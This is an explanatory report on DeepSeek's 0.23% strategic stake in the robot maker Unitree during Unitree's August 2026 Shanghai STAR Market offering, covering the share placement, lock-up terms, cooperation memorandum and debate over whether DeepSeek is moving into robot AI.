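# DeepSeek's August 2026 stake in the robot maker Unitree

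## DeepSeek, Unitree and the share offering that brought them together

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Unitree makes humanoid and four-legged robots. Both companies are based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. In August 2026 Unitree sold shares to the public for the first time, through the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek bought 140.8 million yuan (about $20.8 million) of them, roughly 0.23% of the company. The two also signed a memorandum on cooperation in AI for robots.

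Some observers see the purchase as DeepSeek's first step towards building AI for robots. Others see it as a small gesture of support for a neighbour, or point out that Unitree still has to build the AI for its robots itself. Which view is right depends largely on whether skill with language models carries over to robots, and on how much Chinese AI developers and robot makers already rely on one another.

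### DeepSeek and its money

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023. His fund, High-Flyer Capital Management, did quantitative trading, in which computer models pick the trades. In April 2026, The Information's *Deepseek* page still described the fund as DeepSeek's owner. DeepSeek became famous early in 2025 for models that performed well and cost little. Its models are open-weight, meaning that it publishes the numerical parameters produced by training, so anyone can download and run them without paying DeepSeek. Its income comes from customers who prefer to use the models on DeepSeek's servers.

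That income is small for such a famous company, though it is growing fast. The Information reported in August that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and still made a net loss. In July the same outlet had put its annualized revenue, which projects a short recent period over a full year, at more than $400 million. That is about $33 million a month, nearly half the seven-month total, so the two reports are consistent only if sales rose very steeply towards the summer.

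The company also has a small staff. It had about 300 employees in September, when it announced plans to hire 150 more, according to the finance portal 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026); ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of its researchers. Liang's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) reports that he repeatedly stressed this aim to investors in May. In July managers told investors that they would put open-source models and AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 金融界's *曝DeepSeek拟今年启动IPO！* (2026).

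Liang funded all of this from his own wealth until 2026. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June, raising about 51 billion yuan. The Information attributed the change to alarm at Mythos, a powerful model from the American developer Anthropic. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) lists the main contributions as about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and its investment arm. Most reports put DeepSeek's valuation after the round near 350 billion yuan, though the same article puts it close to 400 billion.

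The terms of the round left Liang in charge, so in practice he decides on purchases such as the Unitree stake. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains that investors put their money into a partnership he manages, received no votes and may not sell for five years. Only a state-backed AI fund, which contributed about 980 million yuan, invested directly and kept its voting rights.

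Within weeks, DeepSeek went back to investors for another 50 billion yuan. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that by 25 July the company had told investors the second round was on hold, after remarks Liang had made to investors leaked and spread online. On 6 August, Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker*, relayed news from Bloomberg that the round had resumed at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), with a target near $8 billion. DeepSeek planned to spend part of the money on its own data centres, the largest of them in Inner Mongolia.

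Demand then pushed the target up. By 12 October, Bloomberg was reporting a target of at least 80 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek大手笔布局机器人AI，领投腾讯前科学家创业公司* (2026). Ten days later, The Information reported that the round had closed. On 30 October it gave a total of 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, and CATL and its chairman together invested the same amount. State-backed investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June.

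DeepSeek has not confirmed the sum, but company registration records support it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), published on 20 November, reports that the partnership holding the new investors' money owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. That stake would be worth about 106 billion yuan, within about 1% of the reported total. The registry also lists the new investors by name, so the round has almost certainly closed.

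DeepSeek's planned stock market listing is much less advanced. The company wants to join the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, where Unitree now trades. In June Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, promised to open one of the board's listing standards to AI companies, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). That standard does not require a company to be profitable. In July Bloomberg's sources expected DeepSeek to apply by early 2027 at the latest. By September CITIC Securities, the investment bank behind Unitree's offering, was examining DeepSeek's books, but the two had not signed the agreement that starts "tutoring", the compulsory stage in which a bank prepares a company for public ownership. Bloomberg reported in October that DeepSeek was aiming for early 2027. At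 the end of that month DeepSeek had still not settled a date, a size or a valuation.

Unitree's own timeline suggests that early 2027 is ambitious. It finished its tutoring on 10 November 2025, according to Pandaily's *DEEP Robotics Begins A-Share IPO Process*, and took another nine months to start trading, even with an unusually fast review.

### Unitree and its robots

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree (宇树科技) in 2016. The company began with four-legged robots and released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023. It also sells parts such as joints, mechanical hands and sensors, and designs many of its own components, including motors, gears and laser scanners.

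Unitree's prospectus for the share sale, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, defines several common terms for such machines by analogy with an animal. The robot body is the hardware, which consists of the frame, the motors that drive the joints and the wiring that carries signals between them. Motion control is the software that keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints. Chinese engineers call it the "cerebellum", after the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The "brain" is the robot model, a large trained model that turns what a robot senses and is told into actions. Embodied AI is the whole field, AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine.

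When someone tells a humanoid to fetch a cup from a table, the robot model has to find the cup in the camera image and work out that the robot must walk over, reach and grip. Motion control has to correct the joints many times a second to stop the robot from toppling as its arm extends and its weight shifts. The body has to supply enough force, quickly enough, for those corrections to work.

Developers build robot models in two main ways. A vision-language-action model learns from examples to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as how a cup will slide if a finger pushes it, and the robot can use those predictions to choose its actions. Unitree became known for its robot bodies and motion control. A language-model developer's experience, if it helps at all, is mostly relevant to the robot model.

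Unitree's revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.70 billion in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. Over those three years the company sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids. It shipped more than 5,500 of the humanoids in 2025, more than any other company in the world. Humanoids grew from less than 2% of revenue in 2023 to almost 52% in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Customers outside China accounted for about 44% of sales in 2025.

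Unitree's 2025 profit is reported both as 278 million yuan, which is net profit, and as 591 million, which is profit before one-off items. The difference is mainly a charge of 349 million yuan that Unitree recorded when its employee share scheme bought new shares that year. The charge used no cash, and the higher figure is the better guide to how the business performed.

Unitree's buyers are mostly people who study robots or put them on show. The 宇树科技 prospectus lists universities, research institutes, technology firms and independent developers as customers. It lists research, software development, teaching, cultural performances and service roles as uses for the humanoids, but not factory work. The four-legged machines have more practical jobs, including industrial inspection and emergency rescue. Laboratories that buy humanoids usually want a sturdy machine to run their own software on,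 which helps explain how Unitree could sell thousands of them before anyone had a dependable robot model to run on them.

Unitree warned investors that short-term demand, such as from robot rental businesses, could weaken and set off a price war. Its growth had already slowed. Revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 but rose 68% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while profit before one-off items fell 53% as costs rose. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 1.15 billion yuan, up 49%, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

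### The offering

A company that wants to join the STAR Market applies to the exchange, whose listing committee reviews the application. The securities regulator must then register the offering. The exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and the committee approved it 73 days later, on 1 June, which was a record according to the China Securities Journal. The regulator gave its approval on 2 July.

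Unitree offered about 40.45 million new shares, a tenth of the enlarged company. A STAR Market offering divides its shares among three groups of buyers:

- **Strategic investors** receive their shares through the strategic placement, a portion that the company and its bank reserve for investors of their choosing. These investors pay the offer price, whatever it turns out to be, and accept a lock-up, a period after listing in which they may not sell. DeepSeek bought its shares this way.
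- **Institutional investors**, such as fund managers, help to set the price. Each submits a bid stating how many shares it wants and what it would pay. The company and its bank throw out the highest bids and fix the offer price with the help of the rest.
- **Retail investors** apply at the fixed price in lots of 500 shares, and a ballot decides who gets them if applications exceed supply. When retail demand is very heavy, some of the institutions' shares pass to the public.

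Institutions bid for 71.46 billion Unitree shares, excluding bids that the company and its bank rejected. That was about 2,761 times the number initially set aside for them, which implies an initial allocation of around 25.9 million shares. This would fit a plan that reserved a fifth of the offering for strategic investors and four fifths of the remainder for institutions, initially leaving some 6.5 million shares for the public. With demand so far above supply, a guaranteed allocation at the offer price was valuable regardless of an investor's view of robots.

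The price was also well above forecasts. Chinese investment banks had expected Unitree to be worth about 40 billion yuan, or roughly 104 yuan a share. At the final price of 150.80 yuan, the company was worth about 61 billion, and the sale raised about 6.1 billion. Unitree had listed projects costing 4.2 billion, nearly half of that for research on robot models.

The last stages of the offering took two weeks, all in August 2026:

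- **5 August:** Institutional investors began submitting their bids.
- **6 August:** Reuters reported DeepSeek's investment from a stock exchange filing. Bloomberg's report that DeepSeek had resumed its own funding round appeared the same day.
- **10 August:** Subscriptions opened at 150.80 yuan a share.
- **19 August:** Unitree's shares began trading at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the offer price. For a moment the market valued the robot maker at about 445 billion yuan, not far below the 500 billion that DeepSeek was then seeking for itself. The price had dropped a long way by 24 August, though it remained high.

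## What DeepSeek bought and what the two companies agreed

DeepSeek agreed to buy Unitree shares before it knew the price. In terms published on 31 July, Unitree stated that all its strategic investors had already signed purchase agreements (宇树科技, 2026). The investors had to pay by 5 August, a day before Unitree and CITIC Securities set the price. DeepSeek had therefore committed to the purchase before news broke that its own second funding round had resumed.

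### One holding, three percentages

The outcome is in the offering announcement that 宇树科技 (2026) published on 7 August. The company that develops the DeepSeek models, whose registered name is 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司, received 933,399 shares:

933,399 shares × 150.80 yuan = 140,756,569.20 yuan

How big a holding this is depends on the total against which one measures it.

| Total | Number of shares | DeepSeek's portion |
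|---|---|---|
| All shares in the offering | 40,446,434 | 2.31% |
| The strategic placement | 8,089,286 | 11.5% |
| All Unitree shares after the offering | 404,464,340 | 0.2308% |

The announcement's allocation table gives only the first percentage, which readers have misunderstood. In his Reuters report on 6 August, Eduardo Baptista described the shares as 2.31% of the strategic placement. That would have been about 187,000 shares costing 28 million yuan, a fifth of what DeepSeek paid.

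DeepSeek bought 2.31% of the shares in the offering, which gave it 0.231% of Unitree, because the offering made up exactly a tenth of the enlarged company. Song (2026) warned against taking 2.31% as the stake in Unitree itself in *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？*, an article for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. A stake of that size would be 9.3 million shares, more than the entire strategic placement, and would have cost 1.4 billion yuan.

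DeepSeek paid the same price as everyone else. The median institutional bid that the bank kept was 152.39 yuan, about 1% more than the offer price. The advantage of the strategic placement was that DeepSeek got more shares. An institutional account could bid for at most 12.5 million shares, and the bids at or above the offer price totaled about 2,618 times the institutions' initial allocation. If the bank had divided that allocation in proportion to the bids, an account that bid for the maximum would have received fewer than 5,000 shares, and DeepSeek received almost 200 times as many.

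### The other strategic investors

Nine investors shared the placement, counting three portfolios of the national social security fund as one.

| Investor | Shares | Portion of the offering | Cost (million yuan) | Lock-up after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee plan | 1,356,100 | 3.35% | 204.5 | 12 months |
| National social security fund | 933,402 | 2.31% | 140.8 | 12 months |
| **DeepSeek** | **933,399** | **2.31%** | **140.8** | **36 months** |
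| Kunlun Capital (China National Petroleum) | 903,290 | 2.23% | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Investment arm of China Southern Power Grid | 903,290 | 2.23% | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital (China Telecom) | 903,290 | 2.23% | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Shanghai Qishan (Tencent) | 903,290 | 2.23% | 136.2 | At least 12 months |
| CITIC Securities' investment arm | 808,928 | 2.00% | 122.0 | 24 months |
| Second employee plan | 444,297 | 1.10% | 67.0 | 36 months |
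| Total | 8,089,286 | 20.00% | 1,219.9 | |

DeepSeek received the largest allocation of any outside company. It was three shares smaller than the social security fund's and about 3% larger than those of the oil, electricity, telecoms and Tencent investors, which all received the same number of shares. Unitree and its bank probably split this part of the placement almost equally among the outside investors, so the exact size of DeepSeek's holding is poor evidence of how much of Unitree it wanted to own.

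CITIC's investment arm had to take part because the exchange requires the bank that sponsors a STAR Market offering to buy some of the shares through a subsidiary. This gives the bank a reason not to overprice them. For an offering of more than 5 billion yuan, the subsidiary must buy 2% of the shares, up to a limit of 1 billion yuan.

DeepSeek stands out from the other investors much more for its lock-up than for the number of shares it bought. Unitree's terms of 31 July required outside investors to hold their shares for at least 12 months. The social security fund and the three state-owned companies accepted that minimum, while DeepSeek agreed to three years. It cannot sell before 19 August 2029, two years after those four investors can start selling.

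Tencent's affiliate must hold its shares until 12 months after the listing or 36 months after another Tencent company, Tencent Technology (Shanghai), first acquired Unitree shares, whichever is later. The second date is later only if that first purchase came after 19 August 2024. Either way, the affiliate's lock-up will end before DeepSeek's, because Tencent already owned shares before the offering.

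Besides DeepSeek, the only investor with a full 36-month lock-up is Unitree's second employee plan, through which ten senior managers and key employees invested an average of about 6.7 million yuan each. The first employee plan, for 161 people, has a 12-month lock-up.

Unitree's announcement gives no reason for DeepSeek's longer lock-up. Song treats it as DeepSeek's own choice and infers that Liang was not after a quick profit. The inference is reasonable, since DeepSeek gave up two years in which it could have sold. But the three-year lock-up only prevents DeepSeek from selling and does not oblige it to work with Unitree during that time.

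### Control of Unitree

The stake gives DeepSeek practically no influence over how Wang runs Unitree, because Wang can win an ordinary shareholder vote even if every other investor opposes him. He directly owned 23.8% of the shares before the offering and 21.4% after it, but some Unitree shares carry more votes than others. With the extra votes and the shares held by an employee holding company he controls, he had 68.78% of the votes before the offering and still has 65.31%, according to Song.

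These figures suggest that DeepSeek has about 0.12% of the votes, or about half its percentage of the shares. Wang's own votes stayed the same, so his percentage fell from 68.78% to 65.31% only because the offering added 40.45 million shares. If each new share carries one vote, that fall means there are now about 801 million votes, of which DeepSeek has 933,399.

Song also found no sign that DeepSeek had obtained a seat on Unitree's board or another role in its management. Neither Wang nor Unitree appeared among DeepSeek's disclosed shareholders in August. According to CITIC's report verifying each strategic investor, Liang controlled 99.72% of DeepSeek, partly through two partnerships. Any cooperation therefore depends heavily on the two founders, each of whom can largely decide alone what his company does.

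### The price and DeepSeek's paper gain

Accounts of the offering describe the same share price as 219, 103 or about 80 times Unitree's profit. All three are price-earnings ratios, which divide a company's market value by its annual profit, and they differ because they use different profits:

- **219** uses Unitree's net profit for 2025.
- **103** uses the 2025 profit before one-off items.
- **About 80** uses forecast profit. It implies a forecast of roughly 760 million yuan, 29% more than the 2025 profit before one-off items.

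The ratio of 103 is the most useful of the three, because the share-scheme charge distorts the first and the third depends on growth after profit fell in the first quarter. The announcement also contains ratios of 197 and 93, which exclude the new shares and so make the price look slightly lower.

DeepSeek paid a high price on any of these measures. The average ratio for Unitree's official industry category, general equipment manufacturing, was 38.56. That category includes many slow-growing companies, so other robot makers offer a fairer comparison. Unitree chose UBTech and Dobot, but both were making losses, so the comparison has to use revenue. Investors valued them at 19 and 20 times their 2025 revenue, compared with 36 times for Unitree at the offer price. In a risk notice on 7 August, 宇树科技 (2026) warned buyers that the shares could fall below the offer price after listing.

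Unitree's shares rose steeply, and at the opening price of 1,100 yuan on 19 August, DeepSeek's holding was worth 1.027 billion yuan. DeepSeek's paper gain of about 886 million yuan was 6.3 times what it had paid and nearly twice its reported revenue for the first seven months of the year. Unitree's price-earnings ratio was then above 750, based on 2025 profit excluding one-off items.

Only about 30 million shares, or 7.4% of the company, could be traded on the first day. Unitree's existing shareholders and the strategic investors were all under lock-ups, and institutions had to keep a tenth of their new shares for six months. When few shares are available and demand is strong, the share price can rise far above what buyers would pay per share for the whole company.

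By 24 August the share price had fallen far below its opening level. Each 100-yuan fall reduces DeepSeek's gain by about 93 million yuan, and the gain would disappear only if the shares fell back to 150.80 yuan. DeepSeek cannot sell any of its shares until August 2029, so the price then matters far more to it than the price on the first day.

### What the memorandum covers

According to 凤凰网, Wang told investors at an online meeting on 7 August that the memorandum set out three areas of cooperation: research and development aimed at AGI, high-performance general-purpose robots, and large AI models. Baptista, citing the stock exchange filing, reported that each company also promised to favour the other in some of its purchases.

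**AGI.** This is the broadest area, since almost any research on robot intelligence could count as a step towards AGI. Unitree's criteria for choosing strategic investors give a better idea of what it hopes to gain. In the offering announcement, 宇树科技 (2026) said that work with a leading developer of large models could improve robots' understanding of complicated scenes and their ability to generalise, which means coping with situations that differ from the training examples. For instance, a robot that has learned to pick up a cup from a bare table should also be able to pick up a different cup from a crowded one.

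A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of work, unlike a factory arm that repeats a single task. According to Baptista, the companies said they would combine DeepSeek's knowledge of AI models with Unitree's work in mechanical engineering, motion control and embodied AI.

**Large models.** Wang was more specific about the help DeepSeek might give here. National Business Daily relayed his answer in *王兴兴回应DeepSeek参与宇树科技IPO战略配售* (2026). He said DeepSeek would offer Unitree competitive commercial terms for technical support, and he gave three examples:

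- **Model architecture** is the design of a model's internal structure. It affects what the model can learn and how much computing power its training takes.
- **Computing clusters** are large groups of processors that work together to train a model. Engineers have to connect them and divide the work so that processors do not stand idle.
- **Data centre operation** means running the buildings that house such equipment, including their power and cooling. Wang added "if any" to this item, so Unitree had apparently not committed itself to having a data centre.

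All of this support depends on what Unitree needs and how its business develops. The mention of commercial terms suggests that Unitree would pay for it, as it might pay any other supplier. Unitree set aside 2.02 billion yuan of the planned proceeds for robot models, including computing power, data collection and training systems. DeepSeek has dealt with some of the same engineering problems in building its language models.

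**Mutual preference.** Unitree would favour DeepSeek when it buys model-training services and technical solutions. DeepSeek would favour Unitree when it buys robots or looks for uses of embodied AI. In its investor criteria, Unitree similarly asks investors that are also potential customers to give priority to testing, adopting or buying its products when conditions are comparable. If the companies apply their preference clause in the same way, each would choose the other over a closely matched supplier, but a rival with a clearly better or cheaper product could still win the business.

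### Why strategic investors sign such agreements

A company such as DeepSeek needs a plan for cooperation to take part in a strategic placement as a business partner. The Shanghai exchange's rules on share offerings list the kinds of investor that may take part. The bank CSC Financial quotes the relevant rule, Article 41, in its verification report on Precilasers (2026), a Shanghai laser maker that was also preparing to join the STAR Market. The article admits:

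- large companies that have a strategic cooperation relationship with the issuer's business, or a long-term vision of cooperation, and their subsidiaries;
- large insurers and national investment funds that intend to invest for the long term, and their subsidiaries;
- certain closed-end public funds whose strategy includes such placements;
- the sponsoring bank's investment subsidiary;
- special plans for the issuer's senior managers and key employees;
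- other investors that laws and exchange rules allow.

Unitree admitted DeepSeek under the first heading. The company stated that DeepSeek was a large company with a strategic cooperation relationship or a long-term vision of cooperation, had important resources in the same industry or supply chain, and could make Unitree more competitive. Under the rule, a vision of future cooperation is enough, so an investor need not have done business with the issuer before.

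Unitree placed the investors from Tencent and the oil, electricity and telecoms industries under the same heading. Its criteria covered investors that might buy robots, bring in customers or help with research, and large industrial groups that might open their existing sites and sales networks to Unitree's machines. An electricity company that could use four-legged robots to inspect its equipment fits these criteria as well as an AI developer does.

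Similar agreements were common well before Unitree's offering. CloudWalk, a Chinese AI company best known for face recognition, listed on the STAR Market in 2022 under an earlier version of the rules. It had nine strategic investors. The law firm Beijing DeHeng described several of their cooperation agreements in its legal opinion on the offering (2022).

One investor, a subsidiary of the state-owned developer of Shanghai's Zhangjiang science park, agreed to offer CloudWalk suitable premises for a regional research centre. Another, the investment company of Shanghai's Pudong district, planned to work with CloudWalk on software for managing the city and to invite it to advise a 5.5 billion yuan investment fund on AI. A third, a telecoms construction firm, agreed to exchange market information and provide technical services. In each case the lawyers summarised the agreement and then concluded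 that the investor met the rule on strategic cooperation. CloudWalk's strategic investors accepted 12-month lock-ups, except the sponsoring bank's subsidiary, which had to hold its shares for 24 months.

The Precilasers offering followed a similar pattern in 2026. The display maker BOE agreed to help test the company's lasers in its factories. Biwin, which makes memory products, planned to choose Precilasers as a laser supplier for its packaging lines, and the chipmaker Hua Hong agreed to open production lines for trials. CSC Financial approved all three plans in nearly identical sentences, finding that they were feasible, that the parties could carry them out within the lock-up period, and that they would make Precilasers more competitive and profitable. Precilasers also declared that none of its outside strategic investors was purely financial.

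The existence of the DeepSeek memorandum is therefore weak evidence of an unusual partnership, because an investor that wanted the shares mainly for profit would have had good reason to sign something similar. Agreements made under these rules can still be sincere. The bank and a law firm have to check each investor's eligibility, and the partners may well go on to do what they describe. The memorandum's importance depends on its content and on what the companies do afterwards.

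The bank's check on timing could also help explain DeepSeek's three-year lock-up. If CITIC applied the test that CSC Financial applied to Precilasers, it had to judge whether DeepSeek and Unitree could carry out their plans before DeepSeek was free to sell. A year may be enough to test a laser on a production line, but research on general-purpose robots takes longer, so a three-year lock-up would have made it easier for CITIC to judge that they could. Neither company has given this as the reason, and 12 months would have met Unitree's published minimum.

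### How far the companies have committed themselves

The laser maker's agreements are also more specific than the public description of DeepSeek's memorandum. The agreement with BOE lists ultraviolet and femtosecond lasers (which emit extremely short pulses) among the products for joint development. The agreement with Biwin identifies the production process in which Biwin would use the lasers and includes a plan for a long-term supply contract. The description of DeepSeek's memorandum lists fields of work and types of technical support, but no particular product or first task.

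Song found that the public documents set out a framework for cooperation but gave no specific projects, purchase orders or dates. They did not say that Unitree would share data from its robots with DeepSeek, or that the two companies would train a particular robot model together. They also did not make Unitree DeepSeek's only robotics partner.

The lack of a data agreement is especially important because developers need records of robots handling objects and moving through real places to train robot models, and such records are much scarcer than text. Baptista suggests that the partnership could give DeepSeek both robots and data from the physical world. But DeepSeek's shares give it no right to that data, so the companies would first have to agree on what to record, who may use it and on what terms.

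These gaps also affect how to read Baptista's opening statement that the companies agreed to "jointly develop AI models for humanoid machines". The phrase has a basis in the memorandum, which provides for joint research and development towards AGI and close cooperation on large models, and in Unitree's investor criteria, which mention research and product development. Humanoids, Unitree's largest source of revenue, are also an obvious use for the results.

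The companies agreed to cooperate on AI models and robots, but the disclosed terms do not commit them to building a shared humanoid model or indicate that work on one has begun. Under those terms, DeepSeek and Unitree engineers could design and train a model together, or Unitree could build its own and pay DeepSeek for advice on the computing cluster.

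## The view that DeepSeek is preparing to build AI for robots

The memorandum commits DeepSeek to very little, so people who think the company is moving into robotics base their argument on Liang's goals, the length of the lock-up and what DeepSeek has done since August.

### From AGI to robots

Song gave the fullest version of the argument on 7 August. DeepSeek's strengths are language, code, mathematics and complex reasoning, and it has released models that handle images as well as text, such as Janus and DeepSeek-VL. Song argues that text and images will not be enough for AGI, because a model must eventually understand space, action and physical cause and effect. To complete tasks as well as answer questions, the model also needs a machine to act through, and Song considers a robot the most direct choice.

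In December, 程 (2026) made a similar case in *DeepSeek悄悄投了一家机器人新公司*, arguing that robots may be becoming a necessary route to AGI because physical feedback, corrected mistakes and records of real work would help train the next generation of models.

The view is plausible because robots can collect data that text and video lack. A language model's training text may describe stuck drawers, and video may show people tugging at them, but neither records how hard anyone pulled. A robot can pull gently, then harder, then at another angle, and log the force and the result each time. Because the robot varies the action itself, its records help separate what opened the drawer from what merely happened at the same moment.

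Song's conclusion follows only if some of the understanding needed for human intellectual work has to come from acting in the physical world, and researchers have not settled whether it does. A model might be able to do all of that work using what text and video contain about the physical world. The argument also doesn't establish when a developer should start working on robots. Liang told investors in May that embodied AI was probably the end point for DeepSeek, according to 聂 (2026), in *DeepSeek，再投一家机器人公司*, which would place robots last in the company's plans.

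Song also makes the more modest claim that DeepSeek could use robots to test its models. Running a model on a real machine would show whether its skill in language and reasoning carries over to vision, spatial understanding and choosing actions. For example, a written plan for clearing a table may look sensible but fail because the robot cannot reach the far side. DeepSeek would need a handful of robots for these tests, which it could buy without owning shares in Unitree. The partnership could also give it help from the engineers who built the robots and their motion control.

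Song's other evidence is the three-year lock-up. Song reads the purchase as DeepSeek publicly backing Unitree over the many other robot companies. Liang had another way to profit from the offering. 何 (2026) reported in *宇树四千亿狂欢B面* that two of his quantitative hedge fund firms also bought shares, through the institutional part of the sale. Together with DeepSeek, they spent nearly 180 million yuan on almost 1.2 million shares. The funds spent roughly 40 million yuan of that and could sell most of their shares straight away.

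Liang also bought through DeepSeek and accepted a three-year wait, which makes a purely financial motive less likely. Such a motive is still possible, because the strategic placement supplied about three and a half times as many shares as his funds received.

### What robot data is and what Unitree has

The most concrete benefit people expect from the partnership is data. Developers train vision-language-action models on large numbers of trajectories, each of which is a recording of a robot doing a task. A trajectory typically combines synchronized records of the video from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and the commands sent to its motors. Some robots also record the force on their fingers. A label gives the instruction, such as "put the bowl in the sink", and may state whether the attempt worked.

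Language-model developers could collect huge amounts of text from the internet because people had already written it for their own reasons. Robot trajectories have to be recorded deliberately. Someone usually has to steer the robot by remote control, repeat the task with different objects in different places, and discard failed recordings that are of no use. An hour of data takes at least an hour to record, and it may transfer poorly to other robots, because a movement that works for one can miss the target on another with longer arms or a different hand.

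The investment adviser 众赢财富通 (2026), in *DeepSeek连投两家补齐具身短板*, put the cost of usable data from real robots at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. It gave no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that price, the entire 2.02 billion yuan that Unitree planned to spend on robot models would buy two to four million hours of data, with nothing left for computing power or staff.

Unitree's fleet looks very attractive by comparison. According to 何, the company announced on 12 August that it had built about 18,000 humanoids in total. If each recorded one useful hour a day, they would produce about 6.6 million hours a year, more than Unitree's whole model budget could buy. No other maker shipped more humanoids in 2025, so on this reasoning DeepSeek chose the partner that could supply the most data.

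Unitree has published little data. By late August it had released 98 datasets, which 何 estimated at several thousand recordings totalling a few dozen hours. AgiBot (智元), a rival Chinese maker of humanoids, released a dataset called AgiBot World in December 2024 that 何 described as the world's first on the scale of a million recordings from real robots. By those figures, Unitree has released well under 1% as many recordings as AgiBot World contains. 何 added that about 80% of the real-robot data used to train GR00T, Nvidia's AI model for humanoid robots, came from AgiBot.

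These figures come from a single newspaper article and cover only public data, and a company could keep its best recordings private. But Unitree probably had no large private collection at the end of 2025, because it said in its prospectus that it had not yet begun collecting real-world data or training robots in factories on a large scale.

The gap is largely due to who buys the robots. Nvidia chose a Unitree humanoid, the H2 Plus, as a reference machine for its Isaac GR00T development platform. 何 objects that the data and models that universities and research institutes produce on that platform stay within Nvidia's software and do not reach Unitree. Laboratories that use other software also have little reason to send Unitree their recordings, because their own research depends on them. DeepSeek does not need Unitree shares to get the datasets that laboratories publish or Unitree's own 98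 datasets, because anyone can download them.

The value of a robot's data also depends on what the robot does. A humanoid that dances on stage produces records of balance and leg movement, which are useful for motion control, already Unitree's strong point. Training an AI model for robots requires records of hands opening packets, sorting parts and moving things around a crowded shelf, which even thousands of hours of dancing would do little to provide.

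The data argument is stronger for recordings Unitree has not yet made. Song notes that part of Unitree's robot-model budget is for real-world datasets covering different kinds of task. DeepSeek's lock-up covers the years when much of that work should happen, but the companies have disclosed no agreement to share the resulting data.

Robot developers are also trying to reduce their need for this data. In June, 钛媒体 (2026) reported in *深度机智获两轮数亿元融资* that the Chinese start-up 深度机智 had controlled a robot using only data from humans, and was assembling a dataset of roughly ten million hours. The company reported this result itself, when it announced new funding. If such methods work for a wide range of tasks, a large fleet of robots will be worth less to DeepSeek, because there are far more people at work than robots.

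DeepSeek's present gain from Unitree is therefore more likely to be a place for tests than a supply of training data.

### What DeepSeek has done since August

DeepSeek's later conduct is better evidence. Before 2026, the company had shown almost no interest in buying stakes in other businesses. *梁文锋开始花钱了* (小饭桌, 2026) relayed reports that Liang once hired two people to look for strategic investments. They considered low-altitude aviation, smart devices and business software, but made no investments.

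By mid-October public information linked DeepSeek to investments in just two companies, Unitree and the start-up Winverse AI, according to 虎嗅's *梁文锋和Winverse之间，早就搭好了一座桥* (2026). Reports had added two more by 7 December, and both are also in robotics or have registered it as part of their business. Some of these steps are much better documented than others:

| Step | Evidence | Position on 7 December 2026 |
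|---|---|---|
| Leading Winverse AI's seed round | Bloomberg's unnamed sources, 12 October | Reported agreement; completion unconfirmed |
| Stake in Lige Wanwu (理格万物) | Chinese media reports from October onwards | Reported as made; unconfirmed |
| 1.25% of Shanghai Wenyu Wali (上海温宇瓦力) | Company registration record, 3 December | Completed |
| Job advertisements naming embodied AI | DeepSeek's website, 1 December | Confirmed |
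| Possible in-house robotics team | Unnamed sources, October | No decision reported |

Hu Han founded Winverse AI in 2026 after leading Tencent's teams for vision-language models and embodied AI. The $400 million in headlines is what the company would be worth after the investment. Constantin (2026) explained in *DeepSeek to back ex-Tencent scientist's $400mn robot AI lab* that DeepSeek would share a round of tens of millions of dollars with the investment arm of the delivery company Meituan. A $40 million round, for example, would buy a tenth of Winverse.

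Bloomberg's sources warned that the valuation and the list of investors could still change. Neither DeepSeek nor Hu commented. 众赢财富通 called the deal complete in November but offered no evidence, while 程 still described it as a plan on 7 December.

Winverse intends to build models that let robots understand spoken instructions and carry out complex tasks, according to 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek拟领投前腾讯AI科学家创业项目，Winverse AI估值或达4亿美元*. Such models need robot-specific training, which a text model does not provide. Winverse has not announced a product, so its technical approach remains uncertain.

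DeepSeek's staff know Hu's work well. He helped create Swin Transformer, a 2021 design that adapted the type of network behind language models to process images efficiently. 虎嗅 traced several of his papers to a group at Microsoft Research Asia where Xie Zhenda, now a DeepSeek researcher, was a long-term intern. Xie was later first author on DeepSeek's paper on mHC, one of three main design changes in its V4 model. These ties would make joint research easier, and 凤凰网 reported that DeepSeek might use its new funds to develop technology with start-ups. But Liang may equally have backed Hu because colleagues could vouch for him.

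Lige Wanwu, a new company, aims to combine language models with embodied AI. Its founder, Yu Tao, worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Tencent, then led work on humanoid models at the robot maker LimX Dynamics. The team there built a whole-body control system, which coordinates a robot's limbs and trunk to keep it upright as it moves.

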